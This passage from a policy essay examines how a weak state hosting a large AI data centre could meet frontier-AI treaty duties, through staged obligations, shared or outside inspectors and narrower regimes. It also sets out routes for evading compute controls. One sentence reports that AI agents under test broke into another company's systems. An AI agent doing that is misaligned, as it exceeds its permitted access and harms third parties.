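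*Law and Order in the European Union*, a later statistical study of violations from 1978 to 2002, finds that neither theory explains why some members break EU law more often than others, and that any explanation must include a government's freedom to act without its parliament. Sedelmeier (2009) also notes that neither theory would have predicted the record of the countries that joined in 2004. This research may imply that the host state's slow parliament, which has yet to give anyone a right of entry, is as large an obstacle as its small regulator.

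The EU is an easier case than many developing countries, where Tallberg says incapacity is lasting and more severe than among EU members. Tallberg also considers the EU's system unlikely to be reproduced elsewhere.

### Four ways to grade a duty

Someone has to decide when a state is capable enough to owe more. If the duty begins whenever the government is able to perform it, a minister who dislikes inspections has a good reason to keep the inspectorate small. Capacity also has no single measure. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity capacity, describes recent work that separates shortages of infrastructure, of skilled people, of a voice in global forums, and of institutions that can turn international norms into domestic enforcement. The host state has plenty of infrastructure, thanks to a foreign company, and almost no enforcement, so an average of the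 two would be useless. The four designs below avoid the problem to different degrees.

**Later deadlines** keep the same rules for every state. The host state might have one year to register its data centre, two to create a right of entry and four to begin inspections. Even the superpowers phased in their obligations under the START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, which spread the cuts over seven years in three stages. Delay is riskier with AI. If computing needs keep falling at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the new inspectors will have spent four years preparing to examine one very large data centre, just as smaller ones become useful for hidden AI work.

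Lighter duties last as long as a state remains in its category. The usual precedent is climate law. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) points to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and its principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which holds all states responsible for climate change but takes their different circumstances into account. Supporters could make a similar case for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) says that differences in development and governance capacity have already hindered international cooperation on AI.

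The climate comparison fits data centres badly. A country that emits little adds little to the global total, so a climate agreement can excuse it. But a single data centre, even in a poor country, may hold enough chips for a frontier project. Other members would lose little by excusing the host state from evaluating models, because no developer is based there. Excusing it from inspection as well would make its data centre attractive to anyone who wanted to hide a project.

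**Duties triggered by an event** depend on what happens in a country rather than on its wealth. The event could be a site crossing a threshold, such as the 1,000 specialised chips that Trager and colleagues suggest for licensing data centres. Most countries would then have very few duties until somebody proposed to build. The host government wants a second data centre, and the treaty could forbid it to connect one to the grid until inspectors were in place, perhaps at the operator's expense. The state could then use its existing power to refuse permission to get the inspectors it lacks. A government that stayed weak to avoid the duty would have to give up the investment. However, the existing data centre would trigger the duty on the first day, when nobody was ready to perform it. Operators might also split a large project into sites of 900 chips each to stay below the threshold.

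**Duties triggered by aid** take effect a set time after help arrives. According to Chayes and Chayes, the Montreal Protocol was the first treaty whose parties agreed to pay a significant share of what compliance would cost developing countries. If donors funded ten inspectors for a state that hosts a data centre, its duty to inspect might begin a year later. But if the donors send nothing, the data centre goes uninspected and no one is in breach. The government could also avoid the duty by declining the money. Counting from a genuine offer of aid, whether or not the government accepts it, would prevent such avoidance.

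A mixture looks better for the host state than any of these alone. The state could hold off on new data centres until it has inspectors. Inspection of the existing one could begin a year after an offer of aid, and no later than a fixed date even if the donors are slow. The state could put off evaluation until a developer moves in.

### Digital law for countries waiting to join the EU

Countries that hope to join the EU already face a version of this problem. Krivokapić and Muftić (2026) advise them on EU digital law in *Transposing the EU Digital Acquis*, a paper from the Share Mediterranean Foundation. Much of the older acquis, the EU's body of law, consisted of directives, which set an aim and leave each country to pass its own law. The newer digital rules are mostly regulations, which apply directly in every member state without national legislation. A candidate can write a directive into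 its own law before joining, but a regulation applies directly only from the day the country joins. The country must be ready to apply the regulation on that day, and Krivokapić and Muftić found no official EU guidance on how to prepare.

They propose a matrix that sorts each law by who enforces it, how much the country needs it now and how soon the country is likely to join.

| Who enforces the law | National priority | Accession | Recommended preparation |
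|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities (data protection) | High | Near or distant | Full adoption of the substance in national law |
| National authorities and the Commission (online platforms, AI Act) | Medium to high | Near | Stand-by laws and preparation of institutions |
| National authorities and the Commission | High | Distant | Find the gaps and set up institutions, then pass temporary laws |
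| The Commission alone (dominant digital platforms) | Low to medium | Near | Minimal legal change, with some institutional preparation |
| The Commission alone | Medium | Distant | Adjust existing laws sector by sector |
| Separate track for security and resilience (finance, cybersecurity) | High | Any | Full or substantial adoption |

Parliament passes a stand-by law now, but it takes effect only when the country joins the EU. This suits Montenegro and Albania, which may join fairly soon. In Serbia or Bosnia and Herzegovina, where accession may be ten years off, it could leave the country without rules for a decade, so Krivokapić and Muftić suggest temporary laws for the parts that are useful at home. Ukraine and Moldova fall between these two groups because their political progress is fast but their institutions are limited, and they should start with their most urgent weaknesses.

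Capacity enters the matrix through national priority rather than as a separate dimension, because Krivokapić and Muftić regard feasibility as often the most decisive filter on what a country should attempt. They warn that imposing complex duties too early may overload institutions and weaken reforms already under way, a more practical version of the claim that rules a state cannot keep damage the others. They also warn against replacing effective enforcement with purely formal adoption. These warnings are in tension, since a stand-by law is purely formal until it takes effect. To resolve this, they propose building the regulator, its budget and its experience in the meantime. This is sensible advice, though the paper offers no evidence yet on whether candidates that follow it do better.

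The host state's parliament could likewise pass the right of entry now and have it take effect when the first inspectors start work, which would remove the slowest step from the timetable. The rest of the arrangement would be harder to copy, because the host state has no equivalent of the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models, so a candidate country can leave the hardest part of the job to the Commission once it joins the EU.

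## The case for having an outside body enforce the rules

If an international body enforced the rules for members of a frontier AI regime, as the European Commission does for EU countries, the host state could perhaps adopt every rule at once rather than in stages. Its parliament would pass the laws, and outside specialists would do the enforcement work that its thirty officials cannot.

### Monitoring as a service

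Trager and colleagues include such a service in their certification plan because they think smaller or less developed states, unlike the United States and China, could not feasibly build capable regulators of their own. Staff of the International AI Organization would check whether the data centre's operator was accounting for its chips and reporting tenants who trained frontier models. The host government would still impose the penalties, and it would have to act promptly when the staff reported a failure to count as fully compliant.

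The state would not have to pay to set up a technical agency, update it whenever the standards changed, or protect company data from theft. In the earlier example, enforcement cost the host state $12 million a year, but it could raise only $4 million. Suppose $9 million of that cost pays for specialists and secure equipment that a single data centre would need for only a few weeks a year. If ten such states shared one team costing $20 million, each would pay $2 million, and the host state's bill would fall to $5 million. The state would still be $1 million short, but donors could cover that far more easily than the original $8 million gap.

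Outside monitoring may also be more credible. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who observed that people would have less confidence in a lift if the owner of the house certified it than if an inspection company did. The host government earns tax from the data centre, so other members have some reason to prefer inspectors it does not employ.

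Model testing is probably the easiest task to share, because a model behaves much the same wherever people use it. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) points out that British and American institutes already test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, and asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. Demand for shared testing should be high. According to Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, most developing countries have no dedicated AI regulator, and many lack even basic data protection law.

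### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a working example. Its Article 88, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, exclusive power to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. The stated reason, in the Commission's *Recital 162*, is to make the best use of expertise at EU level.

Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents from these companies, evaluate their models with access to source code, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, expects central enforcement to avoid the fragmentation that has slowed EU data protection law, which 27 national systems enforce with uneven resources.

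In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the AI Office's supervision to most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and to AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems, including those that banks, police forces and border agencies provide.

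A small member state therefore doesn't need anyone who can test a frontier model, but it still has substantial duties. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes two authorities that every member must appoint. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale, and a market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market. The market surveillance authority needs technical skill because its staff can demand data sets and source code, order corrections and impose fines. It must also handle complaints from the public. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, each member must also run a regulatory sandbox by August 2027, where developers test systems under supervision.

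Members have been slow to do even the first part of this. They had to name their authorities by August 2025, but Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission's public list had a contact point for only eight of the 27. Size does not explain the gaps, since the list, in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, included Cyprus, Latvia and Lithuania but neither Germany nor France. The list was also out of date. By September, Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, counted 72 responsible bodies in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and only Bulgaria and Iceland still lacked a defined structure. Neither count measures how many people these bodies employ or what they can do.

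The AI Office, the central body, is short of staff too. Christoph describes its unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. It has still moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

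Until those facilities are ready, much of the enforcement depends on what developers report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter which complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. A small country that relies on the AI Office has the same weakness and can do little about it alone.

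The AI Act is a better precedent for evaluation than for inspection. It applies to companies that offer models or systems on the EU market, so a tenant who trained a model in the host state's data centre and never offered it in Europe would normally fall outside it. The AI Office also relies on national help when it inspects the AI systems under its control. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms, but if a company obstructs them, the national authority has to assist, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a warrant, the AI Office must ask a national judge, who may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but may not review whether the inspection is needed. The host state has police and judges, but its courts are slow, and a tenant could delete many logs while a judge considered the application.

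### Shared inspectors in aviation and shipping

Aviation regulators have pooled scarce inspectors for decades. ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual*, from the UN's aviation agency, recommends regional safety bodies for states that lack the resources for an effective system of their own. Some of these bodies mainly advise. The head of Uganda's aviation authority, quoted by Business Focus, credits the East African body with technical support and training. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office, based in Vanuatu, goes further and supplies inspectors to small island states without enough work for a full team. Six eastern Caribbean states share one regulator, which licenses and inspects for all of them.

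The results are mixed. According to ICAO's manual, a number of states still have major difficulty overseeing safety despite many projects over several decades. Money is a recurring problem, and speakers at a 2017 forum recorded by ICAO singled out the long-term financing of regional bodies. A shared regulator's failures can also affect every member at once. When the US aviation authority lowered its rating of the eastern Caribbean regulator in 2020, the downgrade affected all six member states. A shared AI inspectorate that overlooked a new way of hiding a training run would overlook it in every country it served.

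Shipping has gone further in delegating to private firms. The country where a ship is registered, called the flag state, must ensure that the ship is safe. Most flag states have classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and Bureau Veritas, inspect hulls and engines and issue certificates on their behalf. Liberia has one of the world's largest fleets, and an American company runs its register from Virginia. The register kept operating from the United States through Liberia's civil wars, and Liberian ships have done well in European port inspections for years. Liberia's record is the best evidence that a state with very little capacity at home can comply with technical rules.

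But delegation can hide neglect. The shipowner usually chooses and pays the classification society, and can switch to a more lenient one. In December 1999 the *Erika*, a Maltese-flagged tanker certified by the Italian society RINA, broke up off Brittany. French courts later convicted RINA over the oil spill. The main treaty on ship safety requires the flag state to "fully guarantee" the surveys it delegates, but a government with no surveyors of its own can hardly judge whether the society did them well, and can collect registration fees for years without finding out.

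Foreign port officials limit this problem by inspecting visiting ships and detaining the worst. Registers with many detained ships lose customers, which gives them a reason to choose surveyors carefully. Data centres do not travel between countries, so an AI regime would need some other check. As a first step, the international body could assign the inspectors and pay them from a common fund, so that operators could not choose their own. It could also send a second team, from another country, to repeat a few inspections each year.

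### When governments let outsiders in, and when they expel them

Few politicians feel threatened by inspections of aircraft and ships, but they might feel threatened by inspections of their country's most valuable taxpayer. Yet some weak states have let foreigners into more sensitive parts of government. Krasner (2004), in *Sharing Sovereignty*, calls it "shared sovereignty" when a state's recognised government signs an agreement that gives outsiders some authority inside the state for an indefinite period. Matanock (2014), in *Governance Delegation Agreements*, treats such deals as a substitute for capacity the state lacks. They differ from occupation because the government consents, but it can later withdraw that consent.

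Liberia accepted the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program (GEMAP) in September 2005, after audits had exposed serious corruption and donors had threatened to withhold support. Foreign experts worked in the finance ministry, the central bank, the port, the airport and other revenue-earning agencies, where important payments needed both their signature and a Liberian official's. State revenue rose strongly, and in 2010, as the programme was ending, Liberia qualified for relief on about $4.6 billion of debt. GEMAP probably deserves only part of the credit, because Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former World Bank economist who wanted many of the same reforms, became president four months after the signing.

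Solomon Islands asked for help in 2003, when armed gangs were extorting money from the treasury. Parliament passed a law giving the Australian-led Regional Assistance Mission to Solomon Islands (RAMSI) full police powers. About 2,200 foreign police, soldiers and civilians arrived, restored order within months and collected some 3,700 guns. Foreigners also worked in the treasury, prisons and courts. RAMSI stayed until 2017 and cost Australia well over two billion Australian dollars, in a country that had about half a million people when the mission began. Four years after RAMSI left, rioters burned part of the capital, and the government asked Australian police to return.

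Guatemala had a harder time agreeing on terms. In 2004 its Constitutional Court objected to a first plan for a UN-backed commission, partly because the constitution allows only the country's public prosecutor to prosecute crimes. A revised agreement let the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) investigate crimes and join cases that Guatemalan prosecutors brought in Guatemalan courts. Congress approved it in 2007, months after police officers murdered three visiting Salvadoran politicians and were then killed in prison.

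Investigators from the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) helped to convict about 400 people. In 2015 they and local prosecutors exposed a customs fraud, and the president, Otto Pérez Molina, resigned and was arrested as a result. *Saving Guatemala's Fight Against Crime and Impunity* (International Crisis Group, 2018) estimates that CICIG contributed to a net reduction of more than 4,500 homicides in a decade. The estimate relies on a comparison with similar countries, so it is suggestive at best.

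The next president, Jimmy Morales, had promised to keep CICIG. In August 2017 the commission and the attorney general asked to have his immunity lifted so they could investigate his campaign finances. Two days later he ordered the head of CICIG to leave the country. The Constitutional Court blocked the order, but Morales refused to renew the commission's mandate, and it closed in September 2019.

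Krasner expects leaders to sign such agreements when they need outside money or support, or when voters trust foreigners more than their own officials. The three cases fit this fairly well. The governments invited outsiders in during a crisis, when refusing looked risky, and Morales turned against them once the crisis had passed and they threatened him personally. Solomon Islands came close to a similar break. In 2006, a new government expelled Australia's high commissioner and barred the Australian head of the national police from returning, but RAMSI stayed.

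The host state would invite AI inspectors in calmer circumstances, to obtain chips and investment. It would be most tempted to expel them if they found a problem that required closing the data centre. CICIG's mandate had to be renewed every two years, so each president had regular chances to end it. A longer mandate for the AI inspectors would help, and so would a rule that chip exports stop when they leave. Trager and colleagues mention tying exports to outside monitoring of companies, but warn that states would probably find this controversial.

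### What the state cannot hand over

A state that lets an outside body enforce the rules usually remains responsible for enforcement. If the outside inspectors miss a secret training run, the other members will still hold the host government to its treaty duty, although its own officials could not have done better. The treaty could instead transfer responsibility to the outside body. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018) lets a member state transfer the oversight of an airline to the EU's aviation agency, EASA, or to another member state, and makes the agency responsible for the tasks it takes over. The Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of civil aviation, also relieves a state of responsibility for certain duties that it formally transfers to another state. EASA explains that a state that only receives help from an oversight support programme remains responsible.

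An AI treaty could follow this model for evaluation and inspection. The host state would be responsible for passing the laws, admitting the inspectors and acting on their reports, and the international body would be responsible for the quality of the inspectors' work. This would be fairer to a weak government and make it harder for the government and the inspectors to blame each other.

Police and court powers are harder to transfer to an outside body. A state did delegate policing under RAMSI, but this became acceptable only after public order had nearly collapsed. Few governments would let foreigners arrest people over a data centre licence. CICIG's design looks more realistic. Outsiders gather the evidence and national prosecutors and judges decide what to do with it, but this means a government can ignore the evidence.

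Another worry is that a country that can always call in foreign experts may never train its own. The riots in Solomon Islands suggest that fourteen years of help may not be enough, though better policing could not have removed the riots' political and economic causes. Guatemala did develop skilled prosecutors alongside CICIG. It lost the best known of them after the attorney general dismissed him in 2021 and he fled the country, so the loss had little to do with training.

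For frontier AI, a permanent lack of some skills may be acceptable. Krivokapić and Muftić advise countries close to joining the EU not to replicate functions that the Commission will perform. Latvia does not need its own frontier testing laboratory if the AI Office has a good one. The host state still needs a few people who can understand an inspection report and challenge a poor one. The AI Office may include national officials in its investigative teams, and an international body could do the same, so that some of the thirty officials learn by taking part.

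Developers have a different objection, that their secrets could leak, so Trager and colleagues would leave the leading developers to their home regulators. For other work they suggest copying how the IAEA handles secret intelligence, with confidentiality agreements, access for only a few staff and punishment for leaks. They add that a state with weak computer security may protect company data better by delegating enforcement than by storing the data itself. If a frontier developer rented machines in the host state, inspectors could often begin with chip counts, power use and network traffic, which reveal much less than a model's code.

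### Which tasks an outside body could take over

The seven tasks divide roughly as follows.

| Task | What an outside body could do | What the host state would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Register computing facilities | Supply the threshold, forms and database | Oblige owners to register |
| License developers and operators | Assess applications and propose conditions | Grant, refuse or withdraw the licence |
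| Obtain model evaluations | Almost all of it | Give the results legal effect |
| Receive incident reports | Staff a desk day and night, and judge which reports are urgent | Respond on its own territory |
| Inspect sites | Supply inspectors and equipment | Provide a right of entry, warrants and police help |
| Control chip re-exports | Track chips and warn of suspicious sales | Check and stop shipments |
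| Punish breaches | Document the breach and propose a penalty | Impose the penalty and uphold it in court |

Evaluation is the easiest task to pool, and punishment is the hardest. Most of what remains in the right-hand column requires legal authority and political will more than rare technical skill, so outside enforcement helps a government that can't enforce the rules much more than one that doesn't want to. The host state could hand over evaluation as soon as it joined. Inspection would have to wait until its parliament passed a law granting right of entry, because foreign inspectors need that law as much as local ones do.

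## The case for binding only the states that matter most

Staged duties and shared inspectors are ways to help the host state join the regime. Some critics of full adoption doubt that it needs to join at all, because so few countries and companies can build frontier AI. Others think it unfair to hold the host state to rules that richer countries wrote for a danger they created. The same alternative would not satisfy all these critics. If the United States and China settled the rules between themselves, the host state would have no obligations but also no say in the rules.

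### Where the chips are

Customs records probably give the best picture of where AI computing is located. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves 18 percent for everyone else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates Europe's share at roughly 5 percent, so the remaining countries together may have about an eighth. *GPU Clusters*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, counted individual sites instead and found similar shares for May 2025, with about three-quarters in the United States and 15 percent in China. Its database covers only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, so its agreement with the customs data is reassuring.

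Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Nvidia designs most of the chips in AI data centres, and factories in Taiwan make the vast majority of them, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

University of Oxford researchers found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries and virtually none in more than 150 others, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. An earlier paper by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, examined how states can govern AI through the computing capacity on their own territory. A country without any such capacity cannot govern AI this way, and inspectors sent there would have no facilities to inspect.

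Stauffacher proposes a model from banking regulation for such a concentrated industry. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left the rest to national regulators. For AI, binding international rules would cover only systems that take more than 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations to train and also show abilities well beyond the previous best. Cooperation on testing methods would be voluntary, and all other AI policy would stay national.

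Most countries would have no frontier AI system to regulate, but a state that hosts a large data centre might. Suppose the data centre has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100. A tenant who rented all of it would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days and 10²⁷ in under ten months. A regime that bound only the states that matter would therefore have to include the host state.

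The host state is fictional, but it would not be the only weak state with a data centre of this size. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that the world's stock of chips was equivalent to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. The 18 percent outside the United States and China is equivalent to about 4 million, enough for forty such data centres. Many of these chips are in rich countries or smaller sites, so the number of weak states with a comparable data centre is probably still small, but it could grow quickly. Epoch AI's data includes a campus planned in the United Arab Emirates for 2030 that would draw 5 gigawatts, 25 times as much as the host state's.

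### Controlling a data centre through its owner

Supporters of a small regime can reply that powerful states already have leverage over foreign data centres, because international law lets a government claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 18 percent of them by number and 48 percent by value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share by value is 56 percent. The US government could order these operators to keep records and turn away certain tenants, even if the local regulator could not enforce such rules itself.

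This would still leave large gaps. The data end in 2024, and 47 percent of the value is in projects with no known American or Chinese operator. Richardson and colleagues could not identify any operator for most of that share.

The US government has since gone further by attaching conditions to the chips themselves. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s.

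The host state's operator would have to watch its tenants closely or risk losing its supply of chips, even without a treaty. But the American rule depends on where a tenant has its headquarters, while a safety regime would have to regulate what the tenant trains. A German or American company could train an untested frontier model in the host state without breaching the American rule.

The same rule counts against the view that weak states can be ignored. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and American officials will consider how effective each country's export controls are when deciding on applications. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that they may also propose import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. The US government, which rejects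 international supervision of AI, has made access to American chips depend partly on other countries' capacity to enforce export controls.

### How chips and computing power slip through

American officials have reason to look at transit countries. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing power. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations behind the estimate.

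Several routes run through South-East Asia. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so would fill half of the host state's data centre. The gap does not prove they went to China, and Singapore is still investigating.

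Small consignments are harder to spot. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. In October, US prosecutors charged a California businessman over a much larger alleged scheme, in which 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. At that price, the average C4ADS shipment was worth slightly less than one server.

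Weak enforcement capacity does not explain all of this. Singapore has some of the most capable officials in the world. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* explains that the Singaporean government prosecutes fraud but does not enforce export controls that the United States imposes alone. Malaysian customs officers were able to seize 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 in October. A common rule that both countries had accepted might achieve more here than training would.

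The smuggling cases also involve chips bound for China, which any serious agreement on frontier AI would have to include. They are therefore better evidence of how chips are smuggled than of where they would probably go under such an agreement. A buyer in a state outside the agreement could use false end-user documents and shipment through a third country just as effectively.

Some customers can build AI models abroad without moving any chips. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build models in rented data centres and take them home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune (2025). Customs officers could have counted every chip and found none missing, because only somebody with access to the data centres' records could have seen what the tenants were doing.

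### Copied models and cheaper training

Open-weight models pose a different problem because their developers publish the numerical parameters that make them work, so anyone can download and modify them. The Chinese models Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek are prominent examples in Mail & Guardian's *How Waico is democratising AI* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the American rule of November formally removed a licence requirement for exporting some model weights.

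On balance, open-weight models support the case for concentrating on powerful states. Only the developer's home government can require tests before a model is published, and once thousands of people have copied the file, no government can recall it. The host state could do little about the model, but it would still have to report serious incidents and prosecute people who used the model for crimes.

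Falling computing needs weaken the case for binding only the states that matter most. If those needs fall threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a project that would fill the host state's data centre today would fit on 750 chips in about four and a half years. At MIRI's sixtyfold rate, that would take about fourteen months. Many universities and companies in weak states could then host such a project. It is less clear whether that would be dangerous, because by 2031 defenders would have much better models than a copy of today's best.

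The evidence brings weak states into scope for some tasks much sooner than for others.

| What brings a state into scope | Tasks it would have to perform | When |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre large enough for a frontier project | Registration, licensing of the operator, inspection | Now, or before it approves such a site |
| Imports or transit of advanced chips | Control of re-exports | Now, even without a large data centre |
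| Open-weight models in use | Incident reports, punishment of misuse | Now, for almost every state |
| Frontier-level training on about 750 chips | Registration and inspection of much smaller sites | Between early 2028 and mid-2031, on the two rates above |

Nothing here gives the host state a reason to license developers or build its own laboratory for testing models.

### Rules that other countries wrote

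A short list of duties would be easier for the host state to carry out, but its government might still resent the list. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms that they did not adequately participate in shaping". The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports similar demands from elsewhere in Africa, Asia and Latin America. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records that Pakistan supported slowing frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

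India has consistently argued that governance must not freeze the gap in capabilities, according to The Tribune. Under Brazil's chairmanship in 2025, leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies called for AI governance that meets the needs of all countries and gives the UN a central role. The G77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, rejected technological monopolies in its 2023 Havana Declaration. In its 2024 AI strategy, the African Union puts Africa's development first and seeks a stronger African voice in global rules.

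None of these governments or groups was responding to a proposal for full adoption with outside inspectors, so it would be wrong to count them as opponents of one. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, even used the same UN debate to call for an international convention on AI. They object most clearly to having no part in writing the rules and no access to the technology.

The complaint about authorship also has a practical side. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that standards reflect the assumptions of the people who write them, while everyone else pays to adapt. For example, an incident-reporting rule written for California might assume a night shift of security engineers, which the host state's thirty officials would have to create.

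The usual measure of exclusion comes from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which found in September 2024 that 118 of the UN's 193 members belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Some of the seven came from the G7 and G20, so many of the absent states had never been invited. *The Global South deserves a say in AI governance*, published in July 2026 by the Chinese state news service ECNS, still cited the figure, and nobody appears to have repeated the count.

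Participation has widened since then. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* records delegations from 163 countries at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. Only 75 states had belonged to any of the seven initiatives. If all 163 countries were UN members, at least 88 of the 118 UN members outside those initiatives must have sent a delegation. But the Dialogue hosts discussions and does not make binding rules. Participation in making binding law has been much narrower. No state from South or South-East Asia helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to Schwab and colleagues, and Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only after it had finished the text.

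The complaint about access also has some basis. Under the November US rule, a Brazilian company needs a licence to import advanced chips into Brazil, whereas a qualifying American-owned company in the same city is exempt if the exporter files reports. The US government cites the risk that chips will be diverted. A Brazilian company that has never smuggled anything may reasonably see the rule as protecting its competitors.

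### Older bargains between strong and weak states

The "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century caused a similar grievance. Western powers obtained low tariffs and their own courts in countries such as China, Japan and Siam, and justified the courts by claiming that local law was defective. In a 1902 treaty, Britain promised to give up its courts in China once it was "satisfied" with Chinese laws and their administration, but it didn't do so until 1943. Japan rewrote its legal codes on European models and was free of the foreign courts by 1899. Turan Kayaoğlu's *Legal Imperialism* (2010) links the end of foreign jurisdiction in Japan, China and the Ottoman Empire to their creation of legal systems that Western governments would recognise.

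Jurisdictional certification looks uncomfortably similar, since outsiders would again judge whether a country's laws and enforcement were good enough. It differs in important ways, because the Western powers got many of their privileges by force, and a few inspectors in one data centre intrude much less than a separate court system. But Britain both benefited from the arrangement and decided when to end it. An AI regime should give that decision to a body in which the host state has a vote, and publish the test in advance.

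The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer parallel. It recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires the other parties to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, it promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties to negotiate on disarmament. India never joined, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*. Brazil joined that year but has refused a stricter inspection agreement, partly because the nuclear powers have kept their weapons.

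Stauffacher reports that developing countries widely believe the promise of peaceful technology has not been fully kept, and expects them to reject an AI treaty if the leading countries seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". A treaty that licensed existing American and Chinese developers and banned newcomers would fit that description. A treaty that applied the same threshold to everyone would be easier to defend, although only rich countries are currently close to it.

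### What would make the terms fairer

Advocates of wide membership can answer that the host state also needs protection from other countries' accidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A month earlier, attacks on data centres in the Gulf had interrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict, according to Stauffacher. The Gulf outages were caused by war, not an AI accident, but they show how badly a distant failure can hurt a country that rents its computing from abroad. Such cases give the host state a good reason to want strict rules for others, but a weaker reason to accept inspectors at home, unless the others make that a condition of their own compliance.

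Excluding the host state could also make it a haven for projects that other governments had turned away, which is the danger behind the weakest-link argument. The host state might profit from that role for a while. But Malaysia and Brazil now face American licensing rules that they had no vote on, and a haven could expect stricter restrictions. For the host state, a treaty that gives it a vote may be fairer than the restrictions other governments would otherwise impose without one.

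Voting rules can address much of the complaint about authorship. The fund that helps developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol has a committee of seven developing and seven developed countries. If its members cannot agree, a decision needs a majority in each group. A similar rule for AI would stop the leading countries from adding duties that the host state could not perform. It would also slow changes to technical thresholds, so members might reserve it for new obligations and leave thresholds to experts.

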